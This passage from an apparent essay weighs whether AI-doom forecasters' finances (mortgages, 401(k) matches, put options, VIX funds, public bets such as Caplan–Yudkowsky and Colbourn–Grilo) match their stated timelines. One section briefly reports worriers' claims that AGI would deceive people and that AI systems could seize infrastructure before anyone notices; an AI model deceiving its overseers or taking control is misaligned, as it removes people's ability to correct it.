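Most forecasters couldn't copy Aschenbrenner even if they wanted to. Lenders will not advance decades of future wages, because a borrower can fall ill, change careers or go bankrupt. They want collateral for a large loan, and for most households that means a house.

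Mowshowitz advises against heavy debt, with mortgages as the one exception. But a mortgage is a poor way to spend money now and avoid repaying it if the world ends, because the repayments start straight away. On $300,000 borrowed over thirty years at 6.5%, they come to about $1,900 a month. After ten years the borrower has paid about $228,000, roughly three quarters of the amount borrowed, and still owes about $254,000. If the world ends that year, as the borrower expected, they never pay the balance. In return for what they have paid, they have had somewhere to live, which they might have rented for much the same money.

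Unsecured loans leave the borrower free to spend the money on anything, but they cost more. A dollar borrowed for a year at interest rate r costs 1 + r dollars if the borrower is still around to repay it. If h is again the yearly risk and we ignore ordinary impatience, an extra dollar of borrowing is worthwhile when

(1 − h) × (1 + r) < 1.

For a forecaster who gives extinction even odds over ten years, h is 6.7%, so borrowing makes sense only at rates below about 7%, and a credit card charging 20% is a bad deal. Bloom's professor, whose yearly risk is about 37%, should be willing to pay up to 58%, so the same card is a bargain for him once he has spent any savings that earn less than it charges. A credit limit caps how much he can borrow, but it doesn't explain why he would borrow nothing. Caplan's claim that sincere pessimists would "obviously" borrow therefore holds for the professor,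 up to his credit limit, but not for many people whose forecasts are still alarming.

People who work in AI may look rich and still have little money to spend. Much of their wealth can be in shares of private companies, which have no open market and which owners often can't sell without the company's consent. In the last week of July, Aschenbrenner tried to sell $3.5 billion of his fund's stake in Anthropic, which was then still private, and Roytburg reports that the deal fell apart. Anthropic was one of the most sought-after companies in the world, and an employee trying to sell a few thousand shares has far less to offer a buyer. Anthropic has since listed on the stock market, but early employees at many other AI companies are still waiting for a listing. A forecaster who holds such shares year after year may be unable to sell them.

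Long bets tie up money that could earn a return elsewhere. Suppose two people each put $10,000 into an account that pays no interest, and the winner takes the $20,000 after seven years. If either could have earned 5% a year by investing the $10,000, it would have grown to $14,071, so the bet is worth taking only at a credence above 70.4%. The forecaster with a 70% credence should refuse, even if they are risk-neutral and fully trust the other side to pay. An account that earned 5% would remove this problem, so a critic who offers a long bet should also offer interest.

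### Why a pension contribution proves little

Retirement saving is the behaviour critics ask about most, but in the United States it is one of the least informative. Many employees save through a 401(k), a retirement account run by their employer, and many employers add money when the employee does. With a full match, $1 from the employee becomes $2. According to the IRS, the US tax authority, most withdrawals before the age of 59½ incur a 10% tax on top of ordinary income tax. That penalty is 20 cents on $2, so an employee who put in $1 and withdrew early would still have $1.80 before income tax.

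For an employee who pays income tax at 22% both now and at withdrawal, and whose contributions come out of untaxed pay, each dollar works out as follows, leaving out investment growth:

| Choice | Before income tax | After 22% income tax |
|---|---|---|
| Take the dollar as wages | $1.00 | $0.78 |
| Contribute with a full match, withdraw early | $1.80 | $1.36 |
| Contribute with a 50% match, withdraw early | $1.35 | $1.02 |
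| Contribute with no match, withdraw early | $0.90 | $0.68 |

A match of 15 cents on the dollar is enough to cover the penalty. But employers normally match contributions only up to a few percent of salary, so the bottom row applies to contributions above that limit.

The match also has to vest, which means the employee must stay long enough to own it. Employees own their own contributions from the start. US law allows an employer to delay vesting of the whole match until the employee has completed three years of service, or to vest a fifth of it after two years and another fifth each year until the sixth. Some employers vest it immediately. Service is counted from when the employee joined, so someone with six years' service owns each new matching dollar as soon as it arrives.

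A new employee who is certain that AGI will arrive in five years and make money useless can still gain by contributing enough to get the full match, waiting four years, and then withdrawing and spending everything. Under the slowest schedule, she will own 60% of the match by then and have $1.09 after tax for every 78 cents of wages she gave up. If her employer uses the three-year rule, she will have $1.36. Her first-year payslip will look the same as that of a colleague who makes the same contributions but doesn't expect AGI.

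The weak point in her plan is getting the money out. Jeff Kaufman's *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024) argues that people with short timelines are often wrong to avoid retirement accounts, but warns that some kinds of withdrawal need the employer's permission or have to wait until the employee leaves. She may therefore have to resign in year four to get her money, though this might not bother her, given what she expects to happen in year five.

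The delay matters more to a forecaster who thinks the end could come at any time. A contribution that turns 78 cents into $1.36 multiplies the money by 1.74. A forecaster who gives even odds of extinction within ten years expects a 76% chance of being alive in four years to collect it, so the contribution is still worthwhile. Bloom's professor, by his own forecast, has only a 16% chance of living that long, and should take the match only if he can withdraw the money within about a year. His pension would be fair evidence against his sincerity if it were locked and voluntary, but some American universities require their staff to contribute, and many employers enrol people by default. Bloom's other question, about saving for his children's education, was a better test because employers rarely match a college fund.

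Kaufman's main example is the Roth 401(k), which is funded with after-tax pay. An employee who leaves can move the money into a Roth IRA and withdraw the contributions without tax or penalty. The IRS's *Early Retirement Distributions and Your Taxes* confirms that the additional 10% tax doesn't apply to after-tax contributions. Kaufman also points out that bankruptcy law protects retirement accounts, up to about $1.5 million by his figure. That protection makes the accounts attractive to someone who borrows heavily because he expects the world to end, the kind of believer critics say they would respect. If he gets the date wrong and goes bankrupt, his retirement savings may be the only asset his creditors can't take.

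All of this depends on American rules. In Britain, savers generally can't touch a private pension before 55, and the age rises to 57 in 2028. A 30-year-old there who expects the world to end within ten years has no cheap way to get the money back in time, so a voluntary contribution is stronger evidence about what they believe than it would be in America.

### The small changes that remain

Critics have a good reply to most of this, which is that some changes require no borrowing and can't ruin anyone. A forecaster can stop making extra pension payments, take a long trip this year or bet $500. Risk aversion and limited access to money may explain why a forecaster didn't mortgage the house, but they don't explain why the forecaster made none of these smaller changes.

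The mathematics of risk aversion supports the critics. Every stake in the table of credences is above zero, and the smaller the stake, the less risk aversion matters. On an even-money bet of 1% of wealth, the forecaster with a 70% credence expects to gain 0.4% of their wealth. With a γ of 4, risk aversion reduces the value of that gain by only about a twenty-fifth. In this model, risk aversion can explain a small stake but not a refusal to bet at all when the odds are good and money would be just as useful after AGI.

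Some people refuse small favourable bets because they hate losing any sum, and others because they don't think an expected gain of $200 is worth years of correspondence with a stranger about what counts as AGI. Accepting a small bet is also weak evidence of how confident a forecaster is, because someone with a 55% credence and someone with a 99% credence should both take a $500 bet at even money. Acceptance shows only that the forecaster's credence is probably above the break-even point, and some forecasters may accept just to stop being asked.

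Mowshowitz concedes part of the critics' case. He advises people with worries like his to save most, but not all, of what they normally would for retirement, and to do the important things on their bucket lists early. If someone says the world is definitely ending very soon, he thinks it fair to check whether that person acts on that belief. If someone says only that it might end, at a date that is hard to know, he thinks the same check easily turns into a "gotcha", because much of normal life would still make sense.

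Mowshowitz's distinction fits the numbers. A forecaster near even odds has little to explain if they take the employer's match, avoid high-interest debt and hold shares they can't sell. But limited access to money does not explain voluntary choices that make their money harder to reach, such as paying into a locked account beyond the match when an ordinary account would do. Nor does it explain paying off a low-rate fixed mortgage early, which gives up cash now for lower bills in the 2040s. Someone who mainly fears losing their job might still want the mortgage gone, but someone who expects extinction or abundance within ten years would get almost nothing for the early payments.

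At 99%, neither risk aversion nor limited access to money gives the professor a reason to keep adding to an ordinary savings account at the same rate as before he reached his forecast. He may not be able to borrow much, and his pension may be locked or compulsory. But if he has $40,000 in that account, he can spend a good part of it this year without asking anyone. Under the two-period model, he would still keep some of it in case he is wrong.

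## Whether believers should bet against the stock market

Believers could also buy put options with a small part of their savings, which requires no loan and can't ruin them. Since October 2024, Tyler Cowen has urged people who fear AI to do this, and he treats their reluctance as a sign that they don't believe what they say. He disputes forecasts of catastrophe but expects AI itself to keep improving. He told a friend that "not much" could stop it or significantly slow it down.

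Cowen's argument depends on a warning period before catastrophe. In *Mistakes in financial economics* he wrote that many of the bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, pass through points of great worry at which the owner of a put could cash in "well before everyone dies". Someone who spent $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts would then collect a large sum while it was still of some use. If the fears proved mistaken, the buyer could think of the money spent as an insurance premium. Cowen wants worriers to keep the rest of their portfolio in investments that gain when prices rise. He comes close to endorsing the trader Victor Niederhoffer's rule that an investor should never go net short, meaning hold a portfolio that gains overall when prices fall.

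Cowen's last claim is that few worriers, if any, buy the puts. In *Effective Altruists and finance theory* he named one exception, the writer Aella, whom he believed to be "in essence short the market". He gives no figures on what worriers hold, so his claim is an impression. It is probably correct, but few private investors of any opinion pay for crash insurance year after year, so the lack of puts is weaker evidence about worriers' sincerity.

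### Answers Cowen had already rejected

The same post listed ten answers that Cowen had heard from worriers and considered "first-order wrong", meaning that people give them to get rid of the question, though he allowed that better versions might exist. He left most of the corrections to the reader. For example, the answer that amateurs shouldn't short the market is right about ordinary short positions, where the possible loss has no limit, but someone who buys a put can lose only what they paid for it.

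Other answers on the list are stronger. "But I don't know when the world is going to end!" is a good reason not to stake everything on one put. Cowen suggests buying a new put each time the old one expires, which means paying every year until the crash comes.

Money has no marginal value after extinction, so people who ask "If the world is ending soon, what do I need money for?" are right about a bet that pays out then. Cowen's put would pay out earlier, and in *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he suggested sending the profits to Somalia to relieve suffering for the few years left. Whether this answers the objection depends on how long the warning period lasts. An extra $100,000 would let someone with two years' notice stop work or give a lot away, but someone with two weeks' notice could do very little with it.

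The reply "Well, I am not buying stocks!" deserves more credit than Cowen gives it. Somebody who moves from shares into cash loses less in a crash and pays no option premium. *Pathetic Protection*, published by the investment firm AQR, compared buying puts with holding fewer shares and more cash. It found that puts offered little protection unless the investor timed them just right around the fall, and could even deepen losses relative to the expected return. A critic who looks only for puts will therefore miss a worrier who has sold half their shares. Cash doesn't gain when prices fall, though, so the worrier would have no windfall to spend.

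### A boom before the end

Two more answers on the list were that Nvidia shares earn far more than a short position, and that things will be really great if the world doesn't end. *Mistakes in financial economics* quotes an August 2026 reply in which the science journalist Tom Chivers combined these ideas. His median expectation was that AI would boost the economy enormously, so going short would be a terrible idea. He also saw a real risk that AI would kill everyone, in which case going short would be pointless.

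Cowen answered that Chivers could stay invested in shares and buy puts "seriously out of the money", which are cheap because they pay only after a very large fall. That would let Chivers profit from a boom while hedging against a crash, but it doesn't give him a reason to want the hedge. He described a boom and an extinction, and a put pays in neither unless prices crash first. If he gives such a crash a 1% chance each year, a put that would pay twenty times its price returns, on average, 20 cents on the dollar from such crashes, and he is right not to buy it.

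An essay from the blog Model Thinking, which another blog reposted as *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), supports Chivers with a formal model. An investor divides savings among a bond, AI shares and other shares. A higher chance of doom makes the investor spend more now, but doesn't change how they divide what they keep. With only one kind of share, the standard formula for the fraction of savings to hold in shares is

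(expected return above the bond) / (γ × variance).

The chance of doom doesn't appear in the formula for how much to hold in shares. Suppose shares beat the bond by 5 percentage points a year and typically swing by 20%, which gives a variance of 0.04. An investor with a risk aversion (γ) of 2 should hold 62.5% in shares, whether the yearly chance of doom is zero or 37%.

The answer depends on the assumption that doom doesn't move share prices before it arrives, which Cowen disputes. If we add a 2% chance each year of a warning that halves share prices, the same investor should hold about 42% in shares. This is a big cut, but the investor still gains when prices rise. Going net short makes sense only if the expected loss from warnings exceeds the 5 percentage points a year that shares otherwise earn, which requires a yearly chance of a halving above 10%. So even a worried believer who accepts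 everything Cowen says about warnings will usually want to hold fewer shares, perhaps with some puts, rather than bet against the market as a whole.

In September 2026 Yglesias answered Cowen by citing bullish tips he had received from people who worry about AI safety. He had followed a tip to buy Nvidia and profited. He would also have profited from a tip to get a job at Anthropic and collect its shares, but he didn't take it. He predicted that this answer wouldn't satisfy Cowen, and Cowen's earlier posts suggest he was right. Cowen calls long positions "easy bets" because they earn a normal return even when their owner is wrong.

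That point holds for a broad index fund, which people with every view of AI own. It is weaker for someone who has most of their savings in one chipmaker and so takes on a lot of risk that a diversified investor avoids. It fails for another of Yglesias's tips, options that pay only if the whole market climbs steeply. Those options expire worthless if the boom doesn't come, just as puts do if the crash doesn't come. A person who keeps buying them is spending money on a forecast of rapid growth, and an observer should count that as evidence of sincerity about a short timeline.

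Owning AI shares is good evidence that the owner doesn't think AI is a bubble, but weaker evidence about what else they expect. An optimist may hold AI shares, and so may a person who fears losing their wages to AI. In the example from Chen's model where AI shares trade at twice the price of other shares relative to dividends, the ratio falls only to 1.7 if one AI leap in five causes extinction. Somebody with a substantial fear of extinction can therefore still want AI shares as insurance for the futures in which people survive, so owning them is almost no evidence about whether the owner expects to be killed.

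### Whether fear would reach share prices first

The objection Cowen has answered most often is that there will be no warning period. At a conference in Berkeley in 2024, several people worried about AGI insisted to him that the end would come as a complete surprise because AGI would be good at deceiving people. In August 2026, someone on Twitter argued to him that AI systems will already control all the infrastructure by the time any humans start worrying about a takeover.

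Cowen first responded, in *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, that people who expect no fall in prices before a catastrophe are predicting that their own argument will never persuade anybody else. He asked why they should be convinced now if twenty more years of evidence won't convince a single marginal investor. He repeated the point in *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies*, noting that the person on Twitter was already a human worried about a takeover. Cowen called the view that any fall would be sudden "obviously absurd", though he conceded that it was not self-contradictory in the narrow sense.

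Investors would not need much persuading for prices to fall. A common way to value a share is to divide its yearly dividend by the gap between the return investors require and the growth they expect in dividends. A share that pays $3, with a required return of 6% and expected growth of 3%, is worth $3 / 0.03 = $100. If investors came to believe that there was a 1% chance each year of everything ending, they would require a return of about 7%, and the share would be worth $75. The market would thus fall by a quarter, even though most worriers think the risk is far higher than 1%.

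But suppose the same news that frightened investors also led them to expect dividends to grow by 4% a year. The gap would be 3% again, and the share would still be worth $100. A worrier can therefore believe that the argument will spread without expecting a crash, as long as expected profits grow as fast as the fear does. The worriers who bought Nvidia shares after the argument persuaded them are a small example. Chow and colleagues take low long-term interest rates as a sign that investors now expect neither extinction nor explosive growth.

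Cowen's twenty years are also too long for many of the people he is arguing with. Someone who expects a takeover in 2029 has three years to persuade investors. Cowen wrote in 2024 that most intelligent North Americans with an interest in the subject had heard the arguments and were "most decidedly not persuaded". A worrier who believes him could reasonably expect few investors to change their minds by 2029.

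Rohit Krishnan changed his mind about this while writing on his blog, Strange Loop Canon. He began on Cowen's side, asking why a worrier wouldn't at least keep renewing long-dated puts, and suggested that a bank might sell a worrier with a few million dollars a custom note linked to an AI collapse. By the end he had accepted that people who expect an instant and unpredictable catastrophe have no bets available, though he complained that their belief is unfalsifiable. That complaint concerns whether the belief is reasonable, and people can sincerely hold unfalsifiable beliefs.

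There is some evidence that fears about AI can move stock prices. In February 2026 Citrini Research published a fictional dispatch from June 2028, with unemployment at 10.2% and the S&P 500 index of large American companies down 38% from its peak. Westenberg reports in *Everything is (going to be) awesome* that IBM then fell 13%, and that software and payments companies lost over $200 billion of market value in a single day. If one essay can do that, a series of real disasters could presumably do much more. But investors were afraid that AI would take those companies' business, not that it would kill people. And $200 billion is well under 1% of the value of the American stock market, so a put that paid only after a large fall in the whole market would have paid nothing.

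Cowen reports and dismisses two objections from the podcast host Rob Wiblin. The first is that a worried investor can't tell which stocks to short. Cowen replied that the risk is then not very systemic. He is right about a general collapse, for which a put on an index is enough, but in February 2026 an investor needed to have picked software stocks to profit. The second objection is about timing. Cowen answered that a person who sees evidence building for calamities in the next ten years should buy some puts anyway, and doesn't need contracts that last ten years.

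A put can also gain value before the market has fallen far enough for it to pay out, because frightened investors will pay more for it. Nassim Taleb, in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), recalls an extreme case from the liquidation of Niederhoffer's fund. Panic alone raised the price of buying back options that had sold for 5 cents to as much as $38, or 760 times the original price, although the market never came close to the level at which they would have paid out. An owner of puts who sells in time might therefore profit even if a warning period scares investors for only a few days.

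### What the puts would cost and return

Cowen named a budget for the puts without estimating their return. Suppose that a worrier spends $5,000 a year on puts that pay twenty times their price in a crash, so a crash brings in $100,000. The worrier gives an AI catastrophe a 5% chance each year and thinks 40% of catastrophes would come with a warning period. The expected yearly payoff from this cause is

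0.05 × 0.4 × $100,000 = $2,000.

The worrier expects to lose $3,000 a year, or 60 cents of every dollar, if AI is the only thing that can cause a crash.

The assumption that a put will pay twenty times its price is demanding. Suppose a stock index stands at 100, and a one-year put that pays $1 for each point the index ends below 70 costs $1. If the index is at 50 when the put expires, the owner collects $20, which is twenty times the price. At 60 they collect $10, and at 71 they collect nothing. Shorter puts don't avoid the problem. Someone who splits the $5,000 evenly among four three-month puts, bought one after another, has only $1,250 in force when the crash comes, so that money must pay eighty times the price to bring in the same $100,000.

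A 5% yearly chance adds up to about 40% over ten years. For other forecasts, with the same $5,000 and the same twentyfold payout, the figures are:

| Chance of catastrophe within ten years | Yearly chance | Expected yearly payoff if 40% of cases give a warning | Share of cases that must give a warning to recover $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | $400 | Not possible |
| 40% | 5.0% | $2,000 | 100% |
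| 50% | 6.7% | $2,700 | 75% |
| 90% | 20.6% | $8,200 | 24% |
| 99% | 36.9% | $14,800 | 14% |

On AI alone, then, puts are a poor purchase for someone near even odds and an excellent one for someone near certainty.

The calculation leaves out crashes with other causes, which would pay the put's owner just as much. Technology shares fell sharply around the world in July 2026, for example, and Krugman, in *The Chips Are Down*, warned against reading much into it. To recover the missing $3,000, the worrier needs an additional 3% chance each year of an ordinary crash as large as the one in the calculation, or about one every 33 years. The American market has fallen by roughly half or more about five times in the past century, but usually over more than a year, so one-year puts would have covered only part of most of those falls.

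Money is also likely to be worth more in a crisis. If the worrier's spending has dropped by a fifth and γ is 2, an extra dollar is worth (1 / 0.8)² = 1.56 times as much to them as it was before the drop. The expected $2,000 is then worth about $3,100. This slightly overstates the value of the puts, since a $100,000 payout would itself end the shortage.

In *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies*, Cowen also argues in the puts' favour that a person who buys them out of savings will not have consumed any less if the world ends suddenly. The worrier in the example sees a 24% chance over ten years of a catastrophe without warning, in which the $5,000 would have been useless anyway. By their own forecast, the puts effectively cost 76% of $5,000, or $3,800.

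With both adjustments, the worrier is about $700 a year short of breaking even, and one ordinary crash of the same size every 230 years would make up the difference. The puts can therefore be worth buying even at a forecast of 40% over ten years. But if the index falls to 60 instead of 50, the payoffs halve and the puts look bad again, so two sincere people with this forecast could easily make opposite decisions.

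The evidence on returns from buying puts is mostly discouraging. *Tail protection for long investors* (2016) describes the average performance of portfolios that hold index options for protection as strongly negative, with occasional rallies in crises. Noguer i Alonso and Al-Fallouji (2026), in *Tail Risk Management with Puts and Trend Following*, trace the loss to option prices, which usually reflect more volatility than the market goes on to have, so buyers pay sellers a premium for insurance.

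They also show that the right protection depends on how quickly the market falls. Puts gain value immediately in a sudden fall. In a long decline, investors can do better by trend following, which means cutting their holdings or going short after prices have been falling for a while. Suppose someone buys a new put each month that pays only if the market falls by more than 10% before it expires. If the market falls by 8% every month for a year, it loses 63% of its value and every one of those puts expires worthless. Following Cowen's advice by buying such puts is therefore poorly suited to someone who expects society to lose control gradually over several years.

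Some investors have done much better. After the S&P 500 fell 34% in five weeks in early 2020, the Financial Times reported that Universa Investments, a fund that Taleb advises, had returned more than 4,000% that year. Advisor Perspectives' *Empirical Support for Tail Risk Strategies* (2020) uses the figure to argue that Taleb, not Asness, was right about crash insurance. Dubach's *Long Volatility Premium* cites a portfolio with 3.3% in Universa and the rest in the S&P 500, which grew by 12.3% a year over ten years, more than the index alone.

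These results make a twentyfold payout believable for a skilled buyer, but they come from a specialist fund and a period that included a crash. Both camps also have a commercial interest, since Universa sells crash insurance and AQR sells trend following. Taleb scorns the index puts that ordinary investors tend to buy, which he says traders call "sucker puts", and recommends spending very small sums on options that pay only in extreme events. He argues that investors should weigh the cost of such options against being able to take more risk elsewhere. A worrier with a large holding of AI shares might find the options worthwhile for that reason.

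### Funds that hold volatility

Cowen also suggested that worriers "go long volatility", meaning buy something that gains when markets become more turbulent. The usual measure of expected turbulence is the VIX, an index calculated from the prices of S&P 500 options. Nobody can buy the VIX itself, so funds hold futures, which are contracts on its level at a later date. As each contract nears its end, the fund replaces it with a later one, usually selling the old contract for less than it pays for the new one.

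Products based on short-term VIX futures lost 94% of their value in the six years to March 2012, or about 37% a year, even though the period included the 2008 financial crisis. The 94% figure comes from research by the finance professor Robert Whaley, which LeCompte summarises in *Buying and Holding Exchange-Traded Products Based on VIX Futures*. At that rate of loss, someone who buys three years before a crisis needs the price to quadruple to get their money back, and someone who buys six years before needs it to rise about seventeenfold.

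The issuer of one such product, TVIX, was frank about this. VIX and More (2022) quotes its prospectus: "The long term expected value of your ETNs is zero." (ETNs are exchange-traded notes, a kind of debt that investors trade like shares.)

Products based on longer VIX futures gained 5.9% over the same six years, and moved against the stock market almost as reliably. An investor prepared to wait for a crash would have done far better with these than with short-term volatility funds, but a gain of under 1% a year is small for a period that included such a large crisis. Short-term funds suit someone who expects panic within months. If a forecaster expects AGI at an unknown date in the next ten years, not owning these funds is no evidence of insincerity, because buying and holding them would be a mistake even if the forecast were right.

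### The forecast that missing puts count against

Owning puts doesn't show that a person expects extinction. *AI investors hedge against losses amid tech stock selloff*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that investors bought puts and insurance against corporate defaults to protect their gains as AI shares fell and borrowing costs rose in autumn 2026. Tunguz's *The AI Skepticism Map* (2026) lists Michael Burry, known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, and Leopold Aschenbrenner as investors with heavy short trades on AI. A person can expect AI to transform the world, as Aschenbrenner does, and still think that particular AI shares are overpriced. Cowen's claim that shorts "reveal your true soul" doesn't allow for this.

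Not owning puts is evidence against a forecaster's sincerity only if they think catastrophe is very likely within a few years and expect public disasters to cause a steep market crash while people still have time to use money. Someone with a 90% credence in catastrophe within ten years can expect to recover the cost of the puts from AI alone if about a quarter of the cases unfold that way. If such a person has spare savings, understands options and has neither bought puts nor sold shares, their finances don't fit their stated forecast.

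Bloom's professor may not expect a usable warning, since the virus plot he described at the festival could begin and end before any investor noticed. But at 99% over ten years, he would break even on puts if only 14% of catastrophes came with one. To justify having no puts, he has to be at least 86% sure that there will be no usable warning, or doubt that the puts would pay anything like twenty times their price. Nate Soares's forecast is "more than 50%". At exactly 50%, puts recover their cost from AI alone only if three quarters of catastrophes come with a warning, so he could reject them without being at all sure that the end will be sudden.

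Some people who fear extinction also predict that a serious AI accident will first shock the public into supporting regulation. They can't then explain their lack of put options by saying that nobody will see the end coming. But the lack of puts might show only that they don't really expect the accident, or don't expect it to hurt share prices, and they could still believe extinction is as likely as they say.

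## Direct bets on AGI and human extinction

A forecaster who doesn't expect fear of AI to affect share prices in time to profit from it can bet against a sceptic instead. But the forecaster can only lose a simple bet that AI will kill everyone by a given date, because extinction would leave nobody to pay the winnings.

Caplan's bets avoid this problem by paying the pessimist in advance, while the money can still be spent. Eliezer Yudkowsky had described a similar scheme in 2007, in which the sceptic pays a sum every year until the predicted date of the apocalypse and then, if it hasn't happened, collects twice that sum every year.

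A bet on these terms looks a lot like a loan. iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* calculates that someone who receives $100 today and owes $200 in ten years is borrowing at about 7.2% a year, with all the interest due at the end. A reader commenting on Econlib (2012) had already argued that a believer needs only debt with a long enough term, not special insurance against the apocalypse.

### Yudkowsky's $100

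Caplan (2017) published the full terms of his bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan sent $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are on the surface of the Earth on that date. He also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AGI they control.

Doubling money in thirteen years takes a return of 2^(1/13) − 1, or about 5.5% a year on top of inflation. To turn this into a probability, suppose Yudkowsky's alternative was a return of 2% above inflation, so that $100 in 2017 was worth 100 × 1.02¹³ = $129 in 2030. If q is the probability that AI ends the world first, his expected repayment is (1 − q) × $200, and he breaks even when

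(1 − q) × 200 = 129,

which gives a q of about 35%. At face value, then, his acceptance shows that he put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 35% or more.

The stake is too small to support that reading. If Yudkowsky had thought extinction impossible, he would have expected the bet to cost him $71 in 2030, or about $55 in 2017 money, and plenty of people would pay $55 to publicise a cause. In 2016 he had bet thousands of dollars that the program AlphaGo would not beat Lee Sedol at Go, and thousands more that Donald Trump would not become president. He lost both bets, while Caplan kept winning his own. In a comment on Caplan's announcement, Yudkowsky explained that he had proposed the new bet, half as a joke, so that Caplan's winning streak would help the world survive. He added that it did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance on my part".

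In a later online argument about who had forecast AGI well, a critic combined the bet with Yudkowsky's tweet about children not living to see kindergarten, and concluded that he had implied a median date of 2028 to 2030 for AI capable of destroying humanity. Yudkowsky said he had mostly told people that nobody knew. The bet alone can't support such an early median. If the yearly risk is constant, a 35% chance over thirteen years works out to 3.3% a year, which puts the median in late 2037.

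The calculation also ignores the option of spending savings, and a larger stake wouldn't fix this. Suppose Yudkowsky had savings earning 2% above inflation. Spending $100 of them in 2017 would leave him $129 poorer in 2030 if the world survived. Taking the $100 from Caplan instead would leave him $200 poorer in that case, and no better off if the world ended. Spending his own savings is therefore the better choice however likely extinction is. The 35% figure applies only to someone who has no savings left to spend and can't borrow for less than 5.5% above inflation.

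Caplan's side of the bet is even weaker evidence of his beliefs about extinction. If he would otherwise have invested the $100, an apocalypse would have wiped out the investment too, so the chance of an apocalypse should not have affected his decision. He could take the bet as long as he trusted Yudkowsky to pay and expected low interest rates. Caplan himself called it primarily a bet that real rates would stay below 5.5%.

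Another reader of the announcement reported a smaller bet with Yudkowsky that is in some ways more revealing. The reader paid him $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that isn't aligned with human values and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if he gives that outcome a 1% chance. He might have thought it so unlikely because such an AI would almost certainly kill everyone, or because he doubted that anyone would build one, so the bet doesn't reveal a timeline either. But his promise to pay is meaningful, because he would owe the money in a world that still had people and money.

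### Colbourn's €10,000

Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has accepted a much larger stake, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024). Vasco Grilo, who puts the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year, gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, he must transfer €20,000, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024, to Grilo or an organisation of Grilo's choice. Payment is due in January 2028, so the bet is still open.

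Grilo wanted more money for animal welfare, which he had come to consider a better cause than preventing extinction. Colbourn mainly wanted to show how serious he was. He also thought PauseAI could do far more good with €10,000 in 2024 than with €20,000 in 2028, and he hoped his high-risk investments would more than double if the world survived.

Colbourn had said AGI was zero to five years away and about 90% likely to be fatal. Doubling money in three years and eight months requires a real return of about 21% a year. If Colbourn could otherwise earn 2%, he would break even at an extinction probability of 46%. He told commenters that he saw a roughly 50% chance of never having to repay, and Grilo noted that Colbourn's median date for extinction fell slightly after the deadline. The bet was therefore close to neutral by his own forecast.

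The commenter Zach Stein-Perlman objected that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000. Colbourn replied, in the discussion of Grilo's post, that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, and that interest on loans backed by his cryptocurrency was about 10% a year and might rise above 15%. Even at 15%, he would have owed about €16,700 in January 2028, compared with €20,000 plus inflation under the bet. The risk to his cryptocurrency explains some of the difference, and the rest is what he was willing to pay for a public demonstration.

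In 2026 Colbourn also accepted Caplan's terms. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn owes $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. The break-even probability is again about 46%. Caplan wrote that nobody since Yudkowsky had tried to make this bet with him, but Colbourn had said in 2024 that he had been trying to interest Caplan without success. Caplan may never have seen the messages. A critic's impression that no pessimist will bet depends partly on which offers the critic sees.

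### Getting the money back

Because the pessimist is paid first, the sceptic has to worry about repayment. One commenter on Grilo's post argued that someone who is nearly sure of doom and thinks money might prevent it would be crazy to hold any back for a creditor. Colbourn replied that he put the chance of doom at perhaps 60%, and that he would honour the bet even at 90%, because people grabbing short-term gains at everyone's expense had caused the danger.

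Grilo didn't need to trust him completely. He expected shares to return 5% a year after inflation, which would turn his €10,000 into about €12,000 by January 2028. A 60% chance of receiving the full €20,000 would match that return, and he expected to realise about 90% of the bet's potential benefits.

Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 and to sell his rental house if he lost, but he and his potential opponents struggled to find a way to secure such large bets. Someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a court probably wouldn't enforce a bet secured by the house. Crypto contracts that pay out automatically would have required him to lock up far more than he owed, in case prices fell.

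Locking up the repayment also removes the benefit of being paid in advance. Instead of setting aside €20,000 so that Grilo gives PauseAI €10,000 today, Colbourn could give PauseAI €10,000 himself and have €10,000 left to spend. Prepaid bets therefore only make sense when the sceptic trusts the pessimist to repay without security and the pessimist expects to earn the repayment later. Colbourn came close to meeting both conditions, but a stranger with a steady job and savings would do better to spend the savings.

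### Deciding whether AGI has arrived

People who disagree about when AGI will arrive can usually bet without prepayment, since both expect to be alive afterwards. They have more trouble agreeing on what would count as AGI. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage published one such bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, so he breaks even in expectation if he thinks this is 91% likely (20,000 / 22,000).

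The easier tasks include following the plot of an unfamiliar film and learning a new video game within hours. The harder ones include writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human help. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so he needs it to succeed at one or more of those three. One reader objected that very few humans can do any of them and said Marcus had got a good deal. Another thought the books and screenplays might be feasible.

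The mathematician Daniel Litt questioned the task of turning arbitrary published proofs into a form that software can check. The two sides then narrowed it to 20 papers that build on mathematics already in formal libraries or close to it, and the AI must succeed on all 20. Judges whom both sides approve will have broad discretion over everything else, so Brundage could lose even if AGI arrives in time, for example if the judges rate its novels poorly.

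The odds are also a poor guide to what Marcus believes. He would expect to break even if he gave AI a 9% chance of falling short, and a later note in the post warns readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. The inference about Brundage is weaker too, because a footnote says that each man has pledged to give his own sum to charity whoever wins, and the result decides only who picks the charity for it. Brundage is therefore risking only his reputation and his say over where his $20,000 goes.

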